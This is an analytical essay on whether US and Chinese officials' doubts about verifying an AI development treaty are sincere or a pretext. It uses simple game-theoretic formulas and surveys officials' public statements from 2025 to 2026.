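Officials can also use a pretext without saying anything they believe to be false. Someone who wants to stay ahead may look hard for flaws in a monitoring plan but accept optimistic claims about winning with little scrutiny. This is motivated belief, in which people's wishes influence what evidence they find convincing. An official may also have several real reasons for refusing a limit and give the most respectable one in public. For example, an official who expects to win may instead cite the difficulty of verification, because that implies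 a willingness to cooperate.

Inconsistent positions can be a sign of motivated belief. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's complaint that some people oppose safety rules for fear of losing to China but support selling it advanced chips. By his estimates, safety rules add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, while export policy could cut the American advantage in compute from thirtyfold to 1.7-fold. People who feared China above all should therefore care much more about the chips. But David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, defended the sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese systems to depend on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. His argument may be sincere even if it is wrong or convenient for chip companies.

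People in the same government also refuse the same agreement for different reasons. When Semafor asked senators about the proposed AI talks with China in May 2026, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said that the countries were competing more than cooperating, that China might not be trustworthy and that the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Verification could help with the worry about trust, but it would not address the competition, and intrusive inspections could increase the risk of theft.

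A coalition against a treaty may settle on verification because it is the one objection that all its members can repeat. Suppose the US Senate, which needs 67 of 100 votes to approve a treaty, is considering one that limits AI. Fifty-five senators support it, 20 would support it with better monitoring, and 25 would reject it in any form. All 45 opponents cite verification. Better monitoring would raise support to 75, enough to approve the treaty. If only 5 of the opponents had sincere doubts and the other 40 would reject the treaty in any form, better monitoring would raise support to 60 and the treaty would still fail.

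Committed opponents can also exploit their colleagues' sincere doubts. Gallagher describes a strategy of blocking treaties by making domestic approval depend on terms that the other country cannot accept. Senators who only wanted stronger inspections could vote for such terms without wanting to block the treaty.

China holds no comparable public vote, so outsiders find it harder to tell who objects and why. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Security officials could hold that position because they fear espionage, and industrial planners could welcome it because they want to catch up. A demand that American companies submit to outside audits first could serve both groups, just as a demand for very intrusive inspections could unite sincere objectors and committed opponents in Washington.

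## The view that both motives are at work, and how they could be told apart

A government can doubt that its rival would comply and also want to stay ahead. These motives reinforce each other, because a government that expects little benefit from a limit will accept very little risk of being cheated. Allan Krass took roughly this view of the Cold War in his chapter for SIPRI, describing a "shifting and indistinct line" between real and spurious concerns. He thought the two sides would still honestly disagree over inspection even if both stopped posturing.

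The mix of motives may also depend on what a treaty would restrict. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that the United States and China both want advanced AI systems to behave as their creators intend, but that neither is likely to give up using AI to recruit spies or find new ways into enemy computers. A government could therefore sincerely doubt that a safety limit can be verified, and raise the same doubt as a pretext for opposing a limit on hacking.

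Saying that both motives are present explains little by itself, because some mix of doubt and ambition would fit almost anything a government did. It is more useful to ask whether better monitoring would change the government's decision about a treaty.

### How much cheating a government can tolerate

Let *M* be the value of a limit both sides keep (called *L* in the earlier arithmetic), with *R* for a race and *C* for being cheated as before, and let *q* be the chance that the other side cheats and escapes detection. If we assume that a breach caught in time does no lasting harm, the government accepts the limit when

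(1 − *q*)*M* + *qC* > *R*.

It can therefore tolerate undetected cheating only as long as

*q* < (*M* − *R*) / (*M* − *C*).

The numerator is what the government gains if both sides keep the limit, and the denominator is what it loses if only its own side does.

With the same illustrative values as before, 4 for *R* and −10 for *C*, a government that values the limit at 6 can tolerate a *q* of up to 2/16, or 12.5 per cent. It refuses if it puts the chance of undetected cheating at 20 per cent, and accepts if better monitoring cuts that chance to 5 per cent. A government that values the limit at 3 has a threshold below zero, so no monitoring can satisfy it.

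A government might instead value the limit at 4.2, only slightly more than the race. Its threshold would then be 0.2/14.2, or about 1.4 per cent, so it would refuse at 20 or 5 per cent but sign at 1 per cent. Its demand for near-perfect monitoring is honest, but other countries could easily mistake it for a government that values the limit at 3, since both keep refusing as the monitoring improves. Ambition raises the value of the race almost to that of the limit, so even a small doubt is enough to make the government refuse.

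The chance of undetected cheating depends on how likely the rival is to cheat and how likely the monitors are to miss it. If a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival will try to cheat, it needs monitors that catch at least 75 per cent of attempts when *M* is 6, and about 97 per cent when *M* is 4.2. Two officials could agree about what a monitoring system can do and still disagree about whether it is good enough, because they disagree about how bad a race would be.

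Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence would be very bad because it could start a war, end in loss of control over the AI, or give a few people enough power to overthrow a democracy. To illustrate how much better restraint would be, they assign a value of 10 to mutual restraint, 1 to a race, and 0 to holding back alone. Under the formula, those values make a 90 per cent chance of undetected cheating tolerable. A government that shared their view of the danger would have little reason to insist on excellent monitoring.

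Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state must fear losing control of its AI before trust becomes the main problem. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states. For two evenly matched states in a race where the winner gains everything and the technology is fairly predictable, the model's formulas imply that each would race even against a rival that paused if it thought losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above about 8.9 times, it would pause whatever the rival did. Between those figures, it would pause if it expected the rival to pause too. Verification can make the difference in this middle range, which Roussel and colleagues call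 "Trust".

### The cost of being inspected

The formula so far treats monitoring as free. If *K* is the transparency cost, a government accepts the limit only if

(1 − *q*)*M* + *qC* − *K* > *R*.

With *M* at 6 and *q* at 5 per cent, the limit is worth 5.2 to the government before subtracting the transparency cost of inspection. Racing is worth 4, so the deal fails if that cost is more than 1.2.

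More intrusive inspection usually catches more cheating but also exposes more secrets. The figures below are invented to illustrate this tradeoff.

| Monitoring | Chance of undetected cheating (*q*) | Transparency cost (*K*) | Value of the deal | Better than racing (4)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote monitoring | 15% | 0 | 3.6 | No |
| Inspectors at declared data centres | 5% | 0.8 | 4.4 | Yes |
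| Inspectors anywhere at any time | 1% | 2.5 | 3.3 | No |

This government accepts the intermediate level of monitoring but rejects the weakest and the strongest. If it lost 1.5 instead of 0.8 from inspections of declared data centres, it would reject all three levels, even though it would rather have a limit that both sides keep than a race.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory around this problem. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and another can respond with war, by arming itself, or by offering a deal. Inspections under the deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than security allows.

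Their most surprising result is that the two states would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring would never have to be perfect. The inspected state could open itself up until the other was satisfied, and both would save the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. Something must also stop states from accepting the inspections that would remove the fear.

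Objecting that inspections are too intrusive is different from objecting that they would miss violations. A government worried about intrusion may believe that inspectors would catch any serious breach, but refuse inspections because of what else they would see. It may also prefer a mutual limit to a race. Its objection still counts as sincere in the sense used here. More sensitive instruments would help a government worried about detection but could make matters worse for one worried about intrusion, which needs inspections that reveal less.

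The harm an inspection does by exposing secrets depends partly on what else inspectors could see at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect more harm where the military runs the inspected sites, and where the government controls the press and has more to hide from its own people. The same inspection might therefore harm China more than the United States, although American AI companies also have valuable secrets to lose.

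Outsiders can mistake a fear of exposure for guilt. Iraq suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use visits to his palaces and security service to help overthrow him. American officials treated his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors to Chinese or American data centres would be just as ambiguous.

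According to the introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need exceptionally large data centres, which states could distinguish from ordinary civilian ones and keep separate from military computing. They acknowledge that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with far less compute.

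Better technology could make verification expose more secrets or fewer. Daley warns that even summary reports of chip use might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. He wants inspected states to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that both sides verify a special data centre, which would then run compliance checks without exposing the underlying data. This could expose fewer secrets without making cheating easier, but Daley considers it unproven that any system could keep them safe from a determined government.

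### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes a government's fear of being cheated but not its own wish to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of a pause between two AI powers. In its example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if they race, 0.6 if it pauses while the other secretly advances, and 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses. Without monitoring, both would cheat. If a cheater is caught in time, both return to the race and the cheater gets only 1.0, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

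This suggests that fairly weak monitoring could deter a rival that makes the same calculation. But if the rival cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government unsure how its rival thinks could reasonably demand much stronger monitoring. A government that hoped to cheat would want weak inspections of its own sites. It might publicly claim to fear espionage, which would be hard to distinguish from a real concern about transparency.

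Gan also shows why a sincere government might change its mind. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster and leaves the other side less time to respond. In his main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. He counts only the cost of running the monitoring system, not the harm from exposed secrets, which would make agreement harder.

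The formula also gives each government a single set of values, so it cannot represent a divided coalition like the Senate opponents described earlier. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own model, noting that a president's party may put the next election ahead of the country's long-term interests. Supporters of a limit can also have different motives. Gallagher observes that domestic groups and negotiating teams sometimes back the same measure for different reasons.

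Coe and Vaynman's theory has a gap that matters more for AI than for most weapons. They treat arming as a waste that both sides would like to avoid. If so, even officials who want military superiority should prefer a deal that gives it to them more cheaply, and wanting to win would not be enough to prevent agreement. But AI development also produces medicines, software and profits, and a cap would sacrifice some of them. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model does not cover such losses. Their example is a hypothetical ban on all motor vehicles between the world wars, adopted because inspectors could not easily tell military ones from civilian ones. A government could therefore prefer an open race for economic reasons, without seeking to dominate anyone.

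### Signs that would separate the views

Nobody outside a government can observe how much it values limiting AI or racing to develop it, but the three views predict different statements and actions from it.

| Evidence | If the doubt is sincere | If the doubt is a cover | If the motives are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Officials name specific gaps in monitoring and what would close them | Officials talk mainly about winning, or cite verification without saying what would be enough | Officials give both reasons, depending on the audience and the limit |
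| Response to better monitoring | The government moves towards a limit | It finds a new objection or ignores the improvement | It moves only if the improvement is large |
| Response to a rival's concession | It drops the demand that the rival has met | It adds demands or withdraws its own offer | It bargains over some limits and stalls on others |
| Effect of the size of the lead | Its attitude depends on how well it can detect a breach and how long it has to respond | Its attitude depends on whether the limit would help it win | Both affect its attitude |

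The reasons officials give are the weakest of these signs, because officials can easily give reasons they don't believe. Those reasons count for more when private records match the public statements.

A government's response to better monitoring is more direct evidence. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of undetected cheating from 20 to 5 per cent persuaded only the government that valued the limit at 6. A further cut to 1 per cent also persuaded the one that valued it at 4.2. Continued refusal after a modest improvement therefore does not prove that the doubt is a pretext. The same is true if the improvement greatly raises the transparency cost.

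A concession on verification can help show whether an objection was sincere, because it removes the stated reason for refusing a limit. If Beijing agreed to admit inspectors to its data centres, an American government that doubted only its ability to detect cheating should become more willing to accept a limit. If Washington raised an unrelated demand instead, its original doubt would look less important. But Beijing would probably ask for the same access in return, and Washington might then hesitate because it had never expected to open its own sites, even if its doubts about detecting Chinese cheating were sincere.

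The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because theorists disagree about which country should want a limit. Daley expects advance warning of large training runs to appeal less to a leader than to its rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise finds that the country more likely to win can prefer a race when its rival does not, if the risk of disaster is low enough. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the leader is more willing to stop. Their formulas imply that if the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both countries pause, it would pause alongside its rival even if losing control did no extra harm. The follower would pause only if it thought losing control was at least 3.6 times as bad as winning was good.

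These conclusions differ mainly because the limits would affect the lead differently. A pause in that model preserves the leader's advantage, whereas advance warning helps the follower respond. A government that mainly wants to win should therefore support limits that preserve its lead, oppose those that let its rival catch up, and change its preferences if it falls behind. A government that sincerely doubts verification may also become more cautious as its lead shrinks, since it would have less time to respond to a breach. A change in a government's position is stronger evidence that it wants to race if its ability to detect and respond to cheating has stayed the same.

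## What American officials say and do when limits are proposed

When senior American officials have rejected limits on AI, they have seldom argued that nobody could check whether China was complying. They more often say that the United States is ahead and must stay ahead, that regulation would do harm, or that people who warn of disaster exaggerate. Vice President JD Vance came closest to a verification objection in a 2025 interview.

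### Whether China would pause too

In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the American government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. According to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said he didn't know. He added that if the United States paused, China might not, and Americans could end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China).

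Vance doubted that China would comply, which is half of a verification objection. He did not address the other half, whether American intelligence or foreign inspectors would notice a violation. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, he thought pausing while China raced would be terrible, but he was unsure how likely that was. He didn't say how much he would value a pause that both countries kept, so it is unclear whether proof of Chinese compliance would have satisfied him. He did take the danger seriously, and had read a paper by an earlier guest who predicted disaster. He worried that AI could soon put an end to cybersecurity.

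By September 2026 Vance was giving different reasons. When reporters asked him about the calls for a pause, he said the administration was concerned but wanted to regulate "smartly", and that the United States had to stay ahead of China in a long-term race, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He also distrusted the AI companies asking for regulation and called their request "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). His answer may have changed partly because the question did. Douthat had described an emergency, whereas the reporters were asking about a proposal from companies whose motives Vance suspected.

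### Opposition to global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the United Nations transcript. He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and raises the danger that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress. He did not mention compliance. In New Delhi the following February, he again said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

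At the UN, Kratsios objected to control by international bodies but praised the "cooperation of statesmen", which leaves room for a deal struck directly between Washington and Beijing. He would be less likely to accept an international inspectorate like the one that monitors nuclear material, and better instruments would not help, because he objects to the inspectorate's authority. The Arms Control Association, in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, took him to be refusing international oversight of any sort, which is broader than what he said.

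The administration's other complaints about global governance have even less to do with detection. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to accuse international efforts of favouring "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and of falling under growing Chinese influence. Trump dislikes global governance on any subject and has called it a form of "coercion and dominance", as Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* notes.

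### The lead as a reason to talk and a reason to refuse

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regards the American lead as a reason to negotiate. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, he told CNBC that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and wanted to base the guardrails on American practices and values, then spread them to the rest of the world.

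On 26 September, just after Xi's state visit, Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). He added that a country in the lead doesn't open its work to the other side. He may have been objecting only to sharing technology, which the United States could refuse to do while still accepting a cap. But he also said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and that remark does apply to a slowdown.

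Trump also said that day that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China, but the two reports suggest different meanings for "they". Reuters places the remark directly after his mention of his talk with Xi, so "they" seems to mean the Chinese. In Al Jazeera's longer quotation, he complains just beforehand about people who want brakes and predict that everybody will die, which suggests that he meant American advocates of a slowdown. Trump does not express doubt in either version that China would keep its word.

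Trump also largely dismisses the risks. In the longer quotation he compared the fear of AI to global warming and the Russia investigation, both of which he considers hoaxes. Two weeks earlier, on a trip to Ireland, he said that unnamed "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not come about, and that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Someone who believes this has little reason to want a limit, even if everyone would comply with it.

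In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks told an interviewer, "I want the US to win this AI race", according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that in May 2026, after leaving that post, he thought the US and China might share some interests, such as keeping powerful models away from rogue actors. He expected only limited results because the two countries still had to protect themselves from each other. He also cited the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons as a success, although neither side can verify it.

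Sacks sounded more alarmed in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 that beat leading American models on several benchmarks. He warned that the United States could lose the race by tying itself up in rules that the rest of the world would not follow, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He was talking about domestic regulation, which China has no obligation to copy, rather than predicting that China would break a treaty. He still put winning first after leaving office, when he might have been freer to say something new. He was not entirely an outsider, though, because he still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

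Congress is divided. On 15 September 2026 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). Days later 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate common rules for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). One of them was Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees technology. The committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes their aim as a formal agreement covering the development, testing and use of frontier models. Seventeen senators are about a quarter of the 67 needed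 to approve a treaty.

As Chris McGuire recalls, the Biden administration also valued the lead. This table sorts his account and 13 other remarks by the reason given.

| Reason given | Speaker and date | Subject | Argument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about compliance | Vance, May 2025 | An American pause in an emergency | China might not pause | Metacast |
| Lead over China | Biden officials, 2021–25 | Managing AI jointly with China | An American advantage is safer | McGuire |
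| Lead over China | Sacks, October 2025 | Policy towards China | The United States must win | Bloomberg |
| Lead over China | Bessent, May 2026 | Talks on guardrails | The lead makes talks possible, so keep it | Lawder |
| Lead over China | Trump, July 2026 | Federal controls on AI | Controls may be needed, but the country must lead | Sen (2026) |
| Opposition to global governance | Kratsios, February 2026 | Global governance of AI | Bureaucracy and central control would hold AI back | AFP |
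| Several: global governance, disbelief in the risk | Kratsios, September 2025 | The UN's role in AI | International control and fear of existential risk threaten progress | United Nations |
| Several: rivalry, distrust | Senator Blumenthal (Democrat), May 2026 | Talks with China | China competes, may be untrustworthy and may steal technology | Semafor |
| Several: distrust, opposition to regulation | Sacks, May 2026 | Talks with China and a federal AI regulator | Rivals must guard against each other, and a regulator is unnecessary | Fox Business |
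| Several: lead, opposition to regulation | Sacks, July 2026 | Domestic rules | Other countries will not follow them | Axios |
| Several: lead, disbelief in the risk | Trump, 13 September 2026 | Slowing down or regulating AI | Whoever wins AI wins, and the feared harms won't happen | Superville and Tang |
| Several: lead, distrust of AI companies | Vance, 14 September 2026 | Calls for a pause | Stay ahead of China and be wary of the companies | IANS |
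| Several: lead, opposition to regulation | Johnson (Republican), 15 September 2026 | A moratorium | It would cost the country its edge | Qi |
| Several: lead, disbelief in the risk | Trump, 26 September 2026 | Brakes on AI and cooperation with China | A leader does not open up, and the fears resemble hoaxes | Reuters, Al Jazeera |

### The missing argument about monitoring

Nine of these 14 remarks cite the American lead. Three express distrust of China, and none mentions inspectors, monitoring or what evidence of compliance would be enough. The remarks are prominent ones, not a random sample, but the speakers include the president, the vice president, the Treasury secretary and the Speaker of the House. If verification were their main objection to a limit, at least one of them would probably have said so.

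Doubt that anyone could check compliance therefore explains American analysts' reservations about limits better than it explains American leaders' refusal of them. McGuire, who has been both an official and an analyst, attributed the Biden officials' thinking to the advantage they hoped to gain, but raised verification in his own analysis. Wagman, who also writes from outside government, makes confidence in the other side a condition of restraint. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* worried about distrust too. Some AI company employees want better verification tools, while chief executives argue, Axios reports, that they cannot slow down for fear that China will catch up.

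The officials were silent about verification partly because most of them were answering questions about domestic rules or a slowdown by American companies, and verification becomes important only when a limit would bind both countries. Johnson was right that the United States would lose its edge if only Americans observed a moratorium. He may have assumed that China would not observe one.

Officials who talk about keeping the lead may also fear being cheated. Trump told a White House meeting in March 2026 that dominance in AI would bring dominance on the battlefield, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. Vance made a similar case to the broadcaster Glenn Beck in an interview covered by Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. People who believe this should fear falling behind a cheating rival as much as they look forward to winning.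 In the earlier example, a government valued a mutual limit at 10, a race at 4 and being cheated at −10, so it needed to think compliance at least 70 per cent likely before signing. If it valued being cheated at −30 because it expected to lose the next war as a result, it would need 85 per cent (34/40). Such a government would talk constantly about keeping its lead, but it might still sign if monitoring were good enough.

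Trump's remarks of 26 September are harder to explain in this way. He had just spent part of a summit discussing AI with Xi, the only leader whose compliance mattered, and 17 senators had asked him to consider a pause that would bind both countries. He could have said that Xi would cheat, which would not have hurt him with most American voters, but he talked about the lead and about hoaxes instead.

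### Bravado and private talks

Voters give Trump a reason to boast that may have little to do with his policy. More than a third of Americans think China leads the world in AI, according to a Pew survey (Seth and Quaggin, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). A president who hears that before an election will want to contradict it. Some of the boasting is meant for Beijing. Before the May summit, Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was leading (Renshaw, 2026, *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads in AI*). Even negotiators who want a deal often claim to be strong and in no hurry.

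The administration has also been more open to rules than Trump's best-known remarks suggest. In late July 2026, after incidents in which AI tools allegedly breached other companies' systems, he said his administration was "looking at controls", according to Sen. He complained that China had virtually none, which is close to worrying that China would not hold back. Even in Ireland he conceded that the country could adopt some guardrails. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details.

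Bessent went further in his dealings with Chinese officials. On 16 September, two days after Trump declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was willing to discuss shared risks with China. That weekend Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed the system for alerting each other to AI incidents that the White House announced on 25 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 10 November he told a New York audience that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026).

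These steps make it hard to believe that the administration considers every danger a hoax. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a cap. An alert channel and the planned exchange of testing methods barely reduce the United States' lead, so a government that preferred racing could agree to both. In the same speech, Bessent said that neither country should have illusions about their differences as they competed for supremacy in AI. Trump and Bessent may disagree, or Trump may speak to the public while leaving the cautious work to Bessent.

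Vance's 2025 answer is better evidence of sincere doubt than anything Bessent has proposed. Vance volunteered the worry about China during a long conversation, while discussing an emergency in which he might have been expected to promise a pause. He also admitted uncertainty, which gains a politician little. But this is only one answer, and he did not repeat the worry when reporters asked him in September 2026 about a pause.

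### How far ahead the United States is

Trump has described the American lead over China in almost the same words for more than a year. On 4 September 2025 he told technology executives that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and "by a great amount", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript (2025). He said "by a lot" again in January, March, July and September 2026.

Experts' estimates of the American lead are smaller and more varied. In January 2026, PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated Trump's claim half true, because experts thought the best Chinese models were only a few months behind, although the United States had a commanding lead in the quality and number of its AI chips. In May, McGuire put the gap between models at eight months, and Sacks expected Chinese models to have advanced hacking abilities within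 about six months. Two months later, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the visible parts of websites), at roughly 40 per cent lower cost. That result does not mean that China had caught up overall. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini in September that the gap was shrinking.

These figures can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. A country may be months behind in the quality of its models and much further behind in the chips it needs to train and run them. Officials can therefore point to chips when they want to call the lead enormous, or to models when they want to call it fragile.

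Trump's attitude has not changed with the estimates of the American lead. On 27 July, the day Moonshot had planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, he again claimed a substantial lead, according to IANS's *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). His administration was then examining whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Kimi K3 made Sacks more worried, but he still recommended light regulation. Trump opposes slowing AI development on the grounds that the country is far ahead, while Sacks opposes heavy regulation on the grounds that China is close behind. The size of the lead therefore probably doesn't determine their positions.

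An official who wanted verification would have a particular reason to care about the American lead over China because, as McGuire argued, a longer lead gives the United States more time to notice a Chinese breach and respond. None of the officials quoted in the table makes that connection. Bessent comes nearest, but he treats the lead as bargaining power.

A wish to stay ahead does not fully explain Trump's refusal either. If that were all he wanted, a mutual speed limit like the one Amodei proposed might have suited him, because it could have preserved a lead he considers large. But Forlini reported that Trump told an audience that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress". He seems to value the progress itself, or to expect the lead to grow, and he doubts the dangers a limit is meant to prevent. If those are his real views, he would prefer racing even if he knew China would comply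 with a limit.

### Export controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China fit more than one of these explanations. In November 2026, Vance said that Nvidia's chips were important for staying ahead in the arms race with China and must not fall into the wrong hands (Gooding, *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales*). A government that wanted only to win would restrict the chips to stay ahead, but one worried about cheating might also restrict them, since a rival with fewer chips would take longer to gain an advantage from a secret project.

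The administration has not restricted chip sales to China consistently. Around the time of the Beijing summit, it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to Lawder. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Selling H200s to China makes little sense if the government cares above all about its lead, or if it wants to keep a secret Chinese project slow. Commercial interests, or Sacks's argument that China should depend on American technology, explain the decision better.

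Stanciuc reported that Bessent and the Chinese delegation kept chip controls out of their discussion when they met in Manhattan in September. Most proposals for a cap on compute would require inspectors to count chips.

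## What Chinese officials say and do when limits are proposed

Chinese officials, like American ones, have not publicly refused a limit on the ground that nobody could verify the other side's compliance. They mostly complain that the United States wants to write the rules and keep the best technology for itself. Unlike Trump, they treat the dangers of AI as real, and they seldom say outright that China must win.

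### The reaction to Amodei's essay

Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September 2026, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He replied that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026). He did not say whether China would accept a limit on terms it considered fair.

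China's Commerce Ministry more bluntly called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan noted that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*). Global Times also warned in its editorial that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it accepted that the risk exists.

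The critics could quote Amodei himself. He had opposed sales of advanced chips to China and asked Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. His prediction was about the restrictions, not the speed limit. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, which Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper contradicted his support for the restrictions.

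### Human control and the right to develop

Xi set out China's official position in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in a speech titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*. According to DW, he said AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation and not "a solo performance by a single country". He also repeated China's objection to the "overstretching" of national security (Fortune, 2026), by which he meant Washington's stated grounds for its technology restrictions.

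One of the speech's four parts dealt with safety. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xi urged countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control" and to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A government could do all of this at home, so the speech does not show what Xi would give up to prevent a loss of control.

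The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Lin described work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He also said China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. He did not mention caps or inspectors. China has done more institution-building than Washington has attempted, but the main purpose of that work is to spread AI.

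Official governance plans have the same emphasis. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an international public good. At the United Nations that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for equal decision-making and for protecting every country's right to develop AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). Kratsios had rejected centralised international control there a day earlier. They disagreed about the UN's role, but a binding cap would conflict with the right Ma defended as much as with Kratsios's opposition to international control.

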